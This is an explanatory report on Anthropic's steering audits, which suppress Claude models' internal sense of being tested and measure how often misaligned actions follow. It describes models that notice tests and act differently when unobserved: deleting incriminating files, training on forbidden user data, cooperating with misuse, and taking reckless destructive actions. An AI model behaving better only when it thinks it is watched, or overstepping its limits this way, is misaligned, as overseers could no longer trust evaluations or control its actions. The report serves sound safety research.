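Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. One test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which put the model in a workplace with emails and software tools and gave it a chance to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never did, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

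The researchers then tried 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as fiction, simulations and fake or suspicious content. Four of these ten had become more active on safety tests during training. The other four directions each came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They pushed the activations away from the chosen direction at every token.

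This intervention uses only one direction at a time, but it is neither brief nor weak. The researchers chose the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text, and they excluded any garbled responses. They scaled the sparse-autoencoder vectors to a fixed multiple of the average activation length, but the card does not give the multiple.

The card reports results for three sets of prompts:

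| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Only some directions led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%. Ten random sparse-autoencoder features of the same length had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and led to no misaligned actions. If the researchers ran each random feature on all 100 prompts, they got about 1,000 responses without a misaligned action, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 8% or 9%. The control is less exact for the four directions from contrasting prompts,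 because those vectors had different lengths.

In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With a test-related direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that an unspoken representation of being tested influenced the refusal. However, the steered model did not reason about the deletion at all, as these models usually do when they misbehave without steering, so the steering may have damaged its reasoning. The directions could also contain some ethical content, although the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

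### Longer tasks and ordinary variation

Anthropic also suppressed these directions in multi-turn audits, in which another AI model set up a scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers used 50 scenarios and a lower strength, because the strength used in the honeypot tests degraded the model's output in longer interactions. Suppressing several of the directions increased misaligned behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one scenario, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the rules.

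The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or tempting situations and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. No condition made it behave worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. These audits are good evidence that a sustained push along one direction can change what a very large model does over a long task. They don't demonstrate control in Zhang's sense, because the researchers set no target for the behaviour and no limit on other changes.

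The same directions explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered honeypot responses from an earlier training version, the activity of four test-related features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. Strong steering can show that a feature is able to affect behaviour even if its natural variation rarely does.

Suppressing test awareness also had a stronger effect on the earlier version, in some cases making its misaligned actions more frequent than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on test awareness. This is plausible, but suppression was also more complete in the earlier version, where almost every direction eliminated mentions of tests. Some of the final model's better behaviour under steering may therefore come from remaining test awareness.

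Another experiment in the same audit changed the output scores instead of the activations. For each token, the researchers computed

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score),

where the old score comes from an earlier model. If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then α = 1 raises it to 4. This exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. It made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often and earlier in its responses, and also made it blunter, without anyone having to find a direction for either tendency.

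### Changed training and weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.5

In response to these findings, Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. It removed parts of the training process that it suspected of increasing test awareness, and it didn't train the model on any honeypot-like prompts. By the end of training, the model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

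In the new audit, Anthropic applied each push at the model's middle layer, with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length at that layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. For a state of length 100, this means a push of 25, which would turn the state by about 14 degrees if applied at right angles to it. Over 500 tokens, the push's energy would be 312,500, or 25 times that of the push of 5 in the earlier example.

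The effects were small and often hard to separate from disturbance:

- In the automated audits, suppression modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but random features had a similar, weaker effect.
- In a blackmail scenario, some directions slightly increased misaligned actions and random features did not. Two other agent tests showed no change.
- In tests of deception and sycophancy, several directions made the scores worse, some made them better, and random features sometimes had effects of similar size.
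- In biology tests, suppressing test awareness or refusal did not significantly change performance, so the audit found no sign that the model was hiding what it knew.

Anthropic judged that test awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, but warned that the two audits used different vectors and tests. The new vectors may also have captured test awareness less well, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the change in training worked.

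### Pushing at every layer in Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic applied the vectors at all layers, with a strength of 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the average activation length at the middle layer. Overall, this was probably at least as strong as the earlier push, which had a strength of 0.25 at a single layer. If each layer's push had a strength of exactly 0.1, the sum of the squared strengths over seven layers would exceed the square of 0.25. This comparison is rough because the actual lengths varied between layers.

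The researchers also changed the controls, replacing random features with vectors made from pairs of contrasting sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls are better matched to the method because they are produced by the same subtraction as the test-related vectors.

Steering with one of the four test-related vectors moderately increased Opus 4.5's misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, but the rate stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from application developers. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in the agent tests and the tests of deception and sycophancy, whatever the researchers suppressed.

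Anthropic also checked whether the push removed test awareness or only stopped the model from mentioning it. It used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The push nearly eliminated open mentions of testing, but unspoken awareness remained fairly high by this measure.

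This counting rule makes false alarms likely. If the oracle wrongly referred to a test for 2% of tokens, independently for each token, about 64% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The drop in the rate under steering is more informative than the absolute rate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a suppressed model has no information about being tested.

The increase in cooperation with misuse has two possible explanations. The model may be less careful when it doesn't recognise a test, in which case unsteered tests underestimate misuse in ordinary use. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, even in real conversations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, commented that the second explanation should not be very difficult to test. One could measure whether the same representation is active when real users make harmful requests.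 If it is, suppressing it removes a safeguard the model normally has.

### Later models in 2026

In its audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, Anthropic continued to suppress the models' internal representations of being tested. Yalvaçer suggests in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that combining internal analysis with measurements of test awareness may be the card's most innovative part. According to *Overview*, a summary of the same card, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the audit transcripts.

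Test awareness did not steadily decline after the changes to Opus 4.5's training. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and Anthropic had so far found "only modest behavioral effects".

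Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, even when internal analysis of its activations indicated that it was aware the actions were wrong. This finding comes from *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card that covers both models.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so independent researchers can't repeat these interventions. They also lack some necessary details, such as the exact intervention strengths used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They can test the same methods on open models, but this wouldn't show whether Anthropic's results are right.

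*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates test awareness and that its evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they judge. If the evaluators share that model's assumptions, they may also miss the same kinds of misbehaviour. Such errors would most affect estimates of how often the model misbehaves. They would affect comparisons between steered and unsteered responses less if the evaluator makes the same errors on both, though steering may change the style of the responses enough to affect the scores.

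The rates also don't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provide opportunities for misbehaviour. If one real task in 100,000 offered an opportunity like those in the honeypots, and the model took 8% of those opportunities, it would misbehave this way in fewer than one in a million tasks. Nobody has published how often real tasks offer such opportunities, and the 8% comes from a steered model that ordinary users don't have.

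### Other developers and released products

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's research priorities at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda called the Sonnet 4.5 audit an influential example and said that making models believe they are not in a test is a goal worth pursuing. He said that simply subtracting activations seemed to stop Sonnet from thinking it was in a test. His description is stronger than Anthropic's own account, in which suppression reduced mentions of tests by varying amounts and often had no effect on misaligned actions. The talk gives no audit results for Google's models.

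In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues steered GPT-4o with sparse-autoencoder features and found that one, for a "toxic persona", strongly affected misaligned behaviour. They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, not to audit a model before release.

The public has used a steered model at least once. In May 2024, Anthropic offered "Golden Gate Claude" for a day. This version of Claude 3 Sonnet kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified a feature for the bridge inside the model. Anthropic did this to demonstrate its interpretability research, not to make the model safer or more useful.

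A standing control would be an intervention that a developer keeps on for ordinary users to hold the model's behaviour within limits. Activation capping and persona vectors could serve this purpose, but the experiments described earlier were research, not deployments. The Claude audits use steering to measure a weakness, and the steered versions often behave worse than the released ones, so these audits are not standing controls either. Anthropic changed the training when it wanted to reduce the influence of test awareness.

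Users may not be able to tell whether a product contains such a control. If a developer stored a steering vector as a bias, its effects on the model's text would look like those of ordinary training.
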